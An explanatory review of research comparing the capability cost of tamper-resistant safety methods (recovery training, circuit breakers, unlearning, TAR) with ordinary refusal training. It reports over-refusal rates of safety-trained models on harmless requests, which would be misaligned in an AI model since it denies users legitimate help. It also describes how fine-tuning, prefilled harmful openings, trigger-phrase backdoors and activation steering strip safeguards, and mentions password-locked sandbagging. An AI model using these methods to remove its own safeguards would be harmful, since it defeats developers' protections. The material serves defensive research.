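# Whether tamper-resistant safety training costs more capability than ordinary refusal training

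## What makes safety training shallow or deep, and how its cost is measured

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Some of what it learns could help someone develop a weapon or break into a computer system, so developers add a later stage of safety training. The ordinary form, refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests but does not remove its ability to fulfil them.

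Ordinary refusal training may be workable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can also filter requests and watch for misuse. Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and train the model further. A short run of this further training, or fine-tuning, often removes the refusals. Researchers have responded with methods meant to make safety harder to remove. Whether these methods reduce general ability more than refusal training does depends on what "harder to remove" means and how one measures the loss.

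### How refusal training works

Developers usually combine two techniques in safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgements into a reward that the model learns to maximise, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer directly.

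Neither technique specifies how far into an answer the safe behaviour should reach. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. When they started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one. Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few words. When Qi and colleagues compared the two models token by token, they found most of the difference at the start of the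 answer.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it, given that first token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor stays as high as pre-training left it. Training also does little to change the second factor, because human annotators do not write answers that start to help and then break off into a refusal. Under RLHF, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

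Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and 87.9% after six. Six updates are very few for teaching a model the content of such answers, so most of that content was presumably already in the weights.

Some safety training does reach further than this. An experiment in *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaced a model's own deliberation with a ready-made decision to refuse or to comply. A forced refusal made a model without safety training perfectly safe, much as the refusal phrases had done for Qi and colleagues. But a forced decision to comply did not make safety-trained models as harmful as untrained ones, so training had changed the rest of the reply too. Depth also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared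 three methods on three model families. In two of the families, plain supervised fine-tuning and a preference method both concentrated the internal refusal signal in the middle layers, whereas training on written-out safety reasoning let it build gradually through the network. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats shallow alignment as a hypothesis with support in selected models and settings, and shallowness is best seen as a tendency of common training methods.

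### Three senses of "deep"

Researchers call safety training "deep" when it has any of three different properties: token depth, representation depth or weight depth.

Token depth means that a refusal holds past the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues tested for it by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. With 5 to 40 tokens supplied, this attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 42% to 57% of the time. After they trained the model on artificial examples that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, the attack succeeded 3% to 5% of the time. The training added very little weight depth, though. When they fine-tuned the improved model on harmful examples, it still gave harmful answers to 55% of requests, compared with 89% for the original model.

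Representation depth means that safety training changes the model's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for a text at a given layer. The main example is representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, which trains the representations of harmful text away from their original directions. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) fed a model an answer that had already turned harmful and compared its representations with those of the unmodified model, so the check did not depend on how the answer opened. Fine-tuning can also defeat this kind of depth. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) ran five fine-tuning attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the attacks, the rerouted version fulfilled an average of 84.8% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the version with refusal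 training alone.

One reason may be that rerouting blocks access to an ability without erasing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested rerouting on a model that showed a certain ability only when the prompt contained a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's. Removing the adapter, the small set of added weights that carried the rerouting, brought back the earlier behaviour. But fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability in that experiment, so how well rerouting holds up depends a good deal on the attack.

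Weight depth, or tamper resistance, means that safety survives changes to the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) define tampering as modifying a model's weights or internal activations rather than its inputs. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if safety scores stay high after a broad range of strong tampering attacks. Tamper resistance always depends on the attacker's budget. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. They put the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed for safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods at several hundred fine-tuning steps.

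The attacker also needs the model to still work after the attack. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful outcome lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged readily complies with harmful requests but may not be able to give much useful help.

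A model can also have weight depth without the other two kinds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then pre-trained models from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text. But when the prompt included a relevant passage, the models used it to answer questions. Rerouted models resisted using the passage but gave way under fine-tuning. No model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

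### Tests of capability and hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), one of four tests that recur in this research, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to dangerous instructions, but not the instructions themselves, and researchers treat a low score as a sign of safety. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part, and they built an 868-question subset without the items that other models could guess from the options alone.

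MMLU measures general knowledge across 57 subjects, again with four options and a chance level of 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options, so its chance level is roughly 10%. A score of 30% is therefore close to guessing on MMLU but well above it on MMLU-Pro. In MT-Bench, the model answers open-ended questions over several turns of conversation, and another language model grades its answers out of ten. MT-Bench has no chance level, but it can reveal a loss of fluency that multiple-choice tests miss. When a safeguard trains the model to refuse rather than removing its knowledge, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a given attack.

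### The alignment tax and the exchange rate

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the general capability that a model loses through safety or alignment training. One example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. As Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recounts, RLHF lowered its scores on some public language benchmarks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. The reasoning in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) is similar: an otherwise identical model without safety training serves as the baseline, so that weaknesses the model already had do not count as a cost of safety. To compare tamper-resistant methods with ordinary ones, the baseline has to move one step along, to the refusal-trained model:

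*alignment tax = capability score of the refusal-trained model − capability score of the hardened model*

Both models in a comparison must come from the same starting model, but in published comparisons they do not always. Tamirisa and colleagues list an MT-Bench score of 8.1 for refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scores of 6.2 and 6.0 for two rival defences. Those defences were applied to Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, so the gap reflects both the defences' effect on capability and the differences between the underlying models.

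Even a clean measurement of the tax means little by itself. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could obtain strong tamper resistance by overwriting a model with noise, and the result would be useless. At the other extreme, a method that changes nothing has no tax and offers no protection. A tax becomes informative only next to the harm it prevents, which suggests an exchange rate:

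*exchange rate = alignment tax ÷ (post-attack harm of the refusal-trained model − post-attack harm of the hardened model)*

One measure divides the capability points a model loses in safety training by the points of post-attack harm the training prevents, so a lower ratio is better. Canale instead measures the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. That comparison is cleaner in principle, but existing defences reach such different levels of protection that a ratio is often the only practical option.

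This worked example uses results from Che and colleagues, who applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each resulting model. Harm here is the model's score on the biology part of WMDP after the most effective of six tampering attacks. Any fine-tuning in these attacks lasted at most 16 steps. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The table rescales MT-Bench scores to be out of 100, and its last two columns apply the formula above to the published scores.

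| Model | WMDP biology after attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | MMLU points per point prevented | MT-Bench points per point prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained baseline | 71 | 64 | 78 | – | – |
| RMU | 57 | 59 | 68 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 66 | 61 | 76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ELM | 71 | 59 | 76 | no harm prevented | no harm prevented |
| TAR | 36 | 54 | 12 | 0.29 | 1.89 |

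ELM lowers MMLU by five points and, once attacked, prevents no harm. TAR appears to lose the least capability per point of harm prevented if MMLU is the only measure of capability, and the most if MT-Bench is, because the model can barely produce fluent text. The noise model, at chance on both multiple-choice tests, would lose 39 points of MMLU and prevent 46 points of harm. Its ratio of 0.85 is not much worse than the ratio for rerouting, so the ratio should be reported alongside the total capability loss, preferably on more than one test. The ratio is also imprecise when little harm is prevented, as with rerouting, where rounding in the published scores could change it noticeably.

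Che and colleagues score each method before any attack by subtracting lost utility from removed knowledge. Rerouting and ELM rank first and second, at 0.96 and 0.95 out of 1, although tampering restores most of the removed knowledge in one case and all of it in the other. This is why the formula uses harm measured after an attack.

### Five kinds of cost

Lower benchmark accuracy is the most visible drawback of safety training and the easiest to quantify relative to the safety gained. Four other drawbacks can be just as important to users.

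Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. A model can keep its full MMLU score and still refuse a security analyst who asks about malware in order to remove it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of cybersecurity defenders, argues for reporting refusals of legitimate requests alongside refusals of harmful ones.

Safety training can also damage harmless knowledge close to the topic it targets. A method that suppresses knowledge of dangerous pathogens may also weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, and an overall average will mostly hide the loss. If all 57 MMLU subjects are weighted equally, a 20-point drop in two of them lowers the average by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology.

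A hardened model may be harder to fine-tune for legitimate purposes, since whatever blocks harmful learning may block other learning too. Qi and colleagues saw this when they constrained how far fine-tuning could shift a model's output probabilities. With a strong constraint on every token, a model trained on harmful examples gave harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, but one trained on school mathematics problems solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining mainly the first five tokens resulted in 4.6% harmful answers and 37.4% of mathematics problems solved. The constraints are part of the fine-tuning procedure, so they can help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service but cannot protect weights that anyone can download.

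Safety training also takes computing power and engineering effort. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the engineering effort as part of a safety tax. The computing power needed varies widely between methods. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier they used to filter pre-training data took 0.83% of the computation spent on training the model, and they left TAR out of their comparison partly because it took so much computation to run.

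## What refusal training costs, and what it costs to extend it past the first tokens

The clearest measurements of how much capability refusal training removes come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers can make one by training a chat model on worked solutions. This tends to weaken its refusals, so developers then add a round of safety training. Testing the model just before and after that round directly measures the capability lost, known as the alignment tax.

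Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, ran this comparison on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a blunt refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, each answer includes long reasoning before the response. The table gives, in per cent, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

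| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal's blunt refusals lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model weaker than the chat model it came from. Training on SafeChain's long refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. For each point of harm removed, the model lost 0.52 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 0.24 with SafeChain. Harm was measured without any attack. AIME has just 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0 to 13.3 is a difference of eight problems, and the MATH-500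 result is stronger evidence.

On two other reasoning models, DirectRefusal again lowered the score on GPQA, the only capability benchmark used for them, by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered it by 1.0 point on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and by 8.1 points on LIMO-32B. On LIMO-32B it did not reduce the rate of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which RLHF also lowered chat models' performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

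### Why the refusal data matters

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on SafeChain did little harm to the DeepSeek model's reasoning because a related DeepSeek model had written the dataset. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and refusals in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the rest. The STAR-1 and R1-ACT datasets also contain safety answers with reasoning. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four tests, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on three.

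| Refusal data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With the original wording, the capability loss was even larger than first measured. Rewriting the training data recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal but little of it for STAR-1, so unfamiliar wording is only part of the cause. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the average score from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original wording and to 60.1 after rewriting.

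Some of the measured loss may come from failures to give a readable answer rather than from lost knowledge. After training on R1-ACT, the 7B model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, well below chance, which suggests that it often failed to produce a readable answer within the 5,000-token limit. Users would still be worse off, but this should be easier to fix than missing knowledge.

Training on more refusal examples also lowers reasoning accuracy. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Yet ten examples were enough to raise average safety from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Most of the examples in a set of 1,000 therefore lower reasoning accuracy and do little for refusals on these tests.

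The capability lost to refusal training can vary widely even when the training data is the same. Training on STAR-1 lowered the MATH-500 score of s1.1-7B by 27 points. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1 lowered its score on the same test from 92.8% to 90.4%. The starting models differ and the evaluation settings may too, so a single figure for this loss would mean little.

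### Smaller updates and harmless examples

The capability lost to refusal training also depends on how much of the model the training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal data but replaced full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 1, the thin matrices are a single column and a single row. Rank-1 updates made three DeepSeek-distilled models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and reasoning stayed close to the original, with slight drops on a few tests.

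Their explanation is that refusal needs a change in very few directions, whereas full fine-tuning changes many and disturbs reasoning along the way. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the damage from LoRA is at most proportional to

*surplus rank ÷ intrinsic dimension of the original ability*

where surplus rank is the rank beyond what the new task needs, and intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions over which the ability is spread. A complex ability such as reasoning should therefore tolerate the update better than a simple one. The prediction held in one test, on the small chat model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out of their tests. A change this small might be just as easy to reverse, so their result bears on the price of shallow refusal and says little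 about deeper safety.

Harmless examples in the training mix protect two things. General reasoning problems protect ability, and harmless requests that merely look dangerous protect against over-refusal. SAVeR² uses both, in reinforcement learning that rewards safe reasoning and safe answers. It also compares the update that safety calls for, *s*, with the update that reasoning calls for, *r*. If the two conflict, so that their inner product ⟨s, r⟩ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

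*s′ = s − (⟨s, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²) · r*

The 7B model's average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The 1.5B and 14B versions gained slightly in capability. Training the 7B model without the reasoning problems gave a MATH-500 accuracy of 90.6% instead of 93.1%, and safety was no better. Training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 this way lowered its MMLU score from 86.6% to 85.3%.

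Over-refusal proved harder to avoid. The untrained 7B model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests. After SAVeR² training without harmless look-alikes, it refused 47.7%. Including the look-alikes reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about three points. With STAR-1, the model refused 35.0%. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect with R1-ACT, which teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering. Their model answered 81.2% of harmless requests after training on the whole dataset, but only 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples.

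Another line of work trains the model on answers it writes itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) notes that doing this naively is difficult because a model with a strong tendency to be helpful rarely produces safe answers to learn from. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, address this with a frozen copy of the model that has safety guidance in its prompt. The model writes an answer, and the copy supplies a target probability for every token. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers, by up to 8.85 points on the smallest DeepSeek-distilled model. The updates were concentrated near the early tokens, where the model either complies or refuses.

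*EOPSA* (2026) reports a similar concentration. About 8% of the tokens carried 80% of the training loss, and much of the remaining signal concerned style and distorted general ability. Its remedy is to train only on the tokens that matter for safety. On this evidence, refusal training that loses little capability makes small changes in few places, but extending refusal past the first tokens requires changes further into the answer.

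### Training the model to recover from a harmful opening

The token-by-token comparison in Qi and colleagues measures how far the change reaches. They paired each of their 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. They then gave the base model and the safety-trained model the same instruction and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of that answer, and compared their predictions for token *k*:

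*Dₖ = Σᵥ p_safe(v) · log [p_safe(v) ÷ p_base(v)]*

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. It includes any difference in the predictions, safe or unsafe, so it has to be interpreted alongside attack tests.

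To extend the change past the first tokens, they built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. They also trained the model on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers. Each batch held 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and the harmless ones carried 80% of the weight in the objective.

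Extending refusal training past the first tokens reduced capability only slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. In further tests reported in the published version of the paper, MMLU rose from 46.3% to 46.6% and school mathematics fell from 25.5% to 25.2%. These results may not carry over to a reasoning model trained without plenty of harmless data in its own words, since Llama-2-7B-Chat had such data and had little reasoning ability to lose.

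The benefit depends heavily on the attack. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled before and after the recovery training.

| Attack or later training | Original | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, HEx-PHI questions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, AdvBench questions | 65.6 | 19.0 |
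| Repeated sampling with varied settings, HEx-PHI questions | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning to adopt an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning to comply when a trigger phrase appears | 90.9 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 |

Recovery training works best against attacks that only need to get the model past its opening refusal. It also protects well when a user fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose and accidentally makes it less safe. It helps only a little against fine-tuning that is meant to remove the model's safety training.

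Its protection is also strongest for openings about as long as those in the training data. In the published version, a model trained on openings of up to 5 tokens still fulfilled 41.8% of requests when an attacker supplied 40 tokens. A model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens fulfilled 4.5% under the same attack, and only 6.7% when the attacker supplied 160 tokens. Training on the longer openings lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 50.9% to 49.5%.

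### Other routes to token depth

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety to incomplete training at later token positions. If that is right, better training on ordinary preference data might help without artificial openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with staged preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, its suppression of unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The method also made the models more robust when an attacker supplied the opening.

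For reasoning models, the equivalent of a harmful opening is a misleading start to the chain of thought. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), half of the training data begins this way. Harmful requests come with unsafe reasoning and harmless ones with overcautious reasoning, and the model has to override both. The original recovery examples teach only the correction from unsafe to safe, so the rest of the training mix has to prevent over-refusal.

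Part of the protection can also be applied while the model is running instead of during training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text, and the separation grows as the answer gets longer. They evidently still reflect harm deep into an answer, even when the model continues writing it. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, train a model to reassess the request and its own partial answer during generation, with less than 0.2x overhead. Both approaches work only if the model is run as intended, and someone with the weights can run it differently.

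### Holding the first tokens in place during fine-tuning

The constraint that protects a model's first five tokens during fine-tuning is a change to the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −Σₜ log π(yₜ), where π(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to the training token at position *t*. Qi and colleagues replace this with

*loss = −Σₜ (2 ÷ βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [π(yₜ) ÷ π₀(yₜ)] )*

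Here π₀ is the original safe model and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both probabilities take the preceding text as given. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient at each position multiplied by a weight:

*wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ · log [π(yₜ) ÷ π₀(yₜ)] )*

When fine-tuning starts, the model is identical to the safe model and every token's weight is 1. A token's weight shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than in the safe model, and it shrinks faster when β is larger. Once a token is 2.7 times as likely as before, its weight is 0.24 with β = 2 but still 0.95 with β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that fine-tuning can change nearly everything except the opening.

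On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the constraint cut the success rate of the obedient-persona attack from 79.5% to 8.1% and of the trigger-phrase attack from 90.9% to 10.9%. It lowered scores after fine-tuning for summaries and database queries by less than two points. It lowered school mathematics scores more on Llama, but not at all on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The method is sensitive to its set-up. Without a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten steps, the persona attack succeeded 69.6% of the time. Combining the constraint with recovery training brought no consistent further gain.

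### The baseline for deeper methods

Shallow refusal training has side effects, and their size depends on the recipe. The same kind of model can lose 39 points of reasoning accuracy after training on 1,000 blunt refusals, or almost none when the data is closer to its own writing, the update is small, or reasoning problems are mixed in. Models often over-refuse even when their accuracy doesn't drop. Extending refusal past the first tokens lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's AlpacaEval win rate by about two points, far less than the difference between a good and a bad refusal recipe. A tamper-resistant method should therefore be compared with a well-trained refusal model, since almost any method would appear to do little damage next to the worst of these recipes.

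## Rerouting the representations of harmful text

Representation rerouting disrupts the internal activations a model would need to continue a harmful answer, whereas recovery training teaches the model what to write after a harmful opening. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced rerouting in 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. When a rerouted model starts a harmful answer, the disruption causes the text to turn into a refusal or nonsense.

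People can phrase an attack in endless ways, but every successful attack has to put the model in a state that produces harmful text. Training that disrupts this state should therefore work against attacks the developers have never seen. If it disrupts only this state, it should also leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged. The evidence that it works against unseen attacks is much stronger than the evidence that it doesn't affect harmless requests.

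### Two datasets and two losses

The training uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safeguards. They discarded any that closely resembled their test questions. The retain set contains text on which training should leave the model unchanged. It includes ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset and requests from the XSTest benchmark that sound dangerous but are harmless. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, they also added harmful requests followed by refusals to the retain set.

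Those existing refusals also make it harder to bring out the harmful state, because a harmful request mostly puts the model into a refusing state. Zou and colleagues avoided this by removing the request from circuit breaker examples and keeping only the harmful answer.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model and a trainable copy process the same text. Let *h* be the original representation at some layer and *h′* the new one. Harmful text contributes

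*rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)*

and retained text contributes

*retain loss = ‖h − h′‖*

Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the losses behave. Suppose the original representation is (3, 4).

| New representation | Cosine with the original | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is retained |
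|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new representation is at a right angle to the old one, and turning it further does not lower the loss. The cosine depends only on direction, so the length can change freely, and in practice it often grew sharply when rerouting took effect. The change from (3, 4) to (4, −3), a right-angle turn, is ideal for harmful text but very bad for retained text. If a harmless request has almost the same representation as a harmful one, and the retain set contains nothing like it, training may reroute the harmless request too.

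The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

*total loss = α(1 − t ÷ 2T) · rerouting loss + α(t ÷ 2T) · retain loss*

The rerouting loss has nearly all the weight at first, when the two models are still almost identical and the retain loss has little to correct. The two losses have equal weight by the last step. For Llama, *α* was 10, so halfway through training the rerouting loss had a weight of 7.5 and the retain loss had a weight of 2.5. If a harmful example had reached (4, 3) by then and a retained example had moved by 0.5, the total loss would be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, and the retained example would account for 15% of it. With the same errors at the last step, the retained example would account for 34%.

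Zou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full weights, because this was more stable and preserved the model's other behaviour better. They put the adapters in layers 0 to 20 and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each and about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so it needs negligible computing power.

Some design choices in the published version favour capability over protection. Without refusals in the retain set, Llama's average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but its MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.7. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 was also trained with the loss from the unlearning method RMU, which pushes harmful representations towards a random direction. This gave an attack success rate of 2.8% and an MT-Bench score of 7.1, compared with 7.0% and 7.5 for the published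 cosine loss.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, without an attack and under nine attacks. The Open LLM average combines six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. The last column shows the percentage of harmless requests each model refused in a sample from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

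| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM average | Average attack success (%) | WildChat refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7 | 2.0 |
| Mistral with rerouting | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| R2D2 | 6.00 | 61.2 | 31.7 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama with rerouting | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Cygnet | 8.21 | 71.9 | 0.8 | – |

These models are small and now old, but the results explain why the method drew so much attention. Llama lost half a point on the Open LLM average while attack success fell by 34.3 points, or about 0.015 points of capability lost for each point of reduction in attack success. Supplying the start of a harmful answer worked 84.9% of the time before rerouting and 3.3% afterwards, while the success rate for steering the model's activations fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. However, none of these attacks changed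 the model's weights, and fine-tuning, which does, restores much of the harmful behaviour.

Both models had one loss larger than their averages suggest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, Llama fell from 78.6% to 76.8% and Mistral from 84.8% to 82.6%. Gains on other tests, especially in school mathematics, kept Mistral's average steady.

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues also found little loss of capability when they tested the released Llama model in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025). It averaged 66.5 across eight benchmarks, compared with 67.1 for the original. Zou and colleagues also rerouted a version of Llama that calls software tools. When an attacker forced the model to begin a tool call, it carried out 14% of harmful requests, compared with 82% before rerouting. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from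 74.8 to 76.0.

R2D2 appears to make a much worse trade-off between capability and safety, but the table cannot show how much capability its safety training removed. Its developers used adversarial training, which trains a model against a stream of prompts optimised to break it. They had otherwise given the model only supervised fine-tuning, so it did not share Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2's training history. The individual scores also suggest that the two models differ in more than safety training. R2D2 scores higher on MMLU (61.3% against 59.1%) but much lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (45.5% against 66.8%). Without TruthfulQA, the gap in the Open LLM average shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.8. The comparison of protection is more informative. The kind of attack used in R2D2's training succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but another automated attack succeeded 68.7% of the time.

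Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has higher capability scores than the original, and almost no attacks on it succeed. Its higher scores don't show that circuit breakers have a negative alignment tax, because its developers combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, and the paper doesn't include a model with all the other changes but no circuit breakers. Rerouting alone lowered Llama's Open LLM average by 0.5 points, so Cygnet's 3.1-point gain presumably comes from the other changes.

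### Harmless requests that the model refuses

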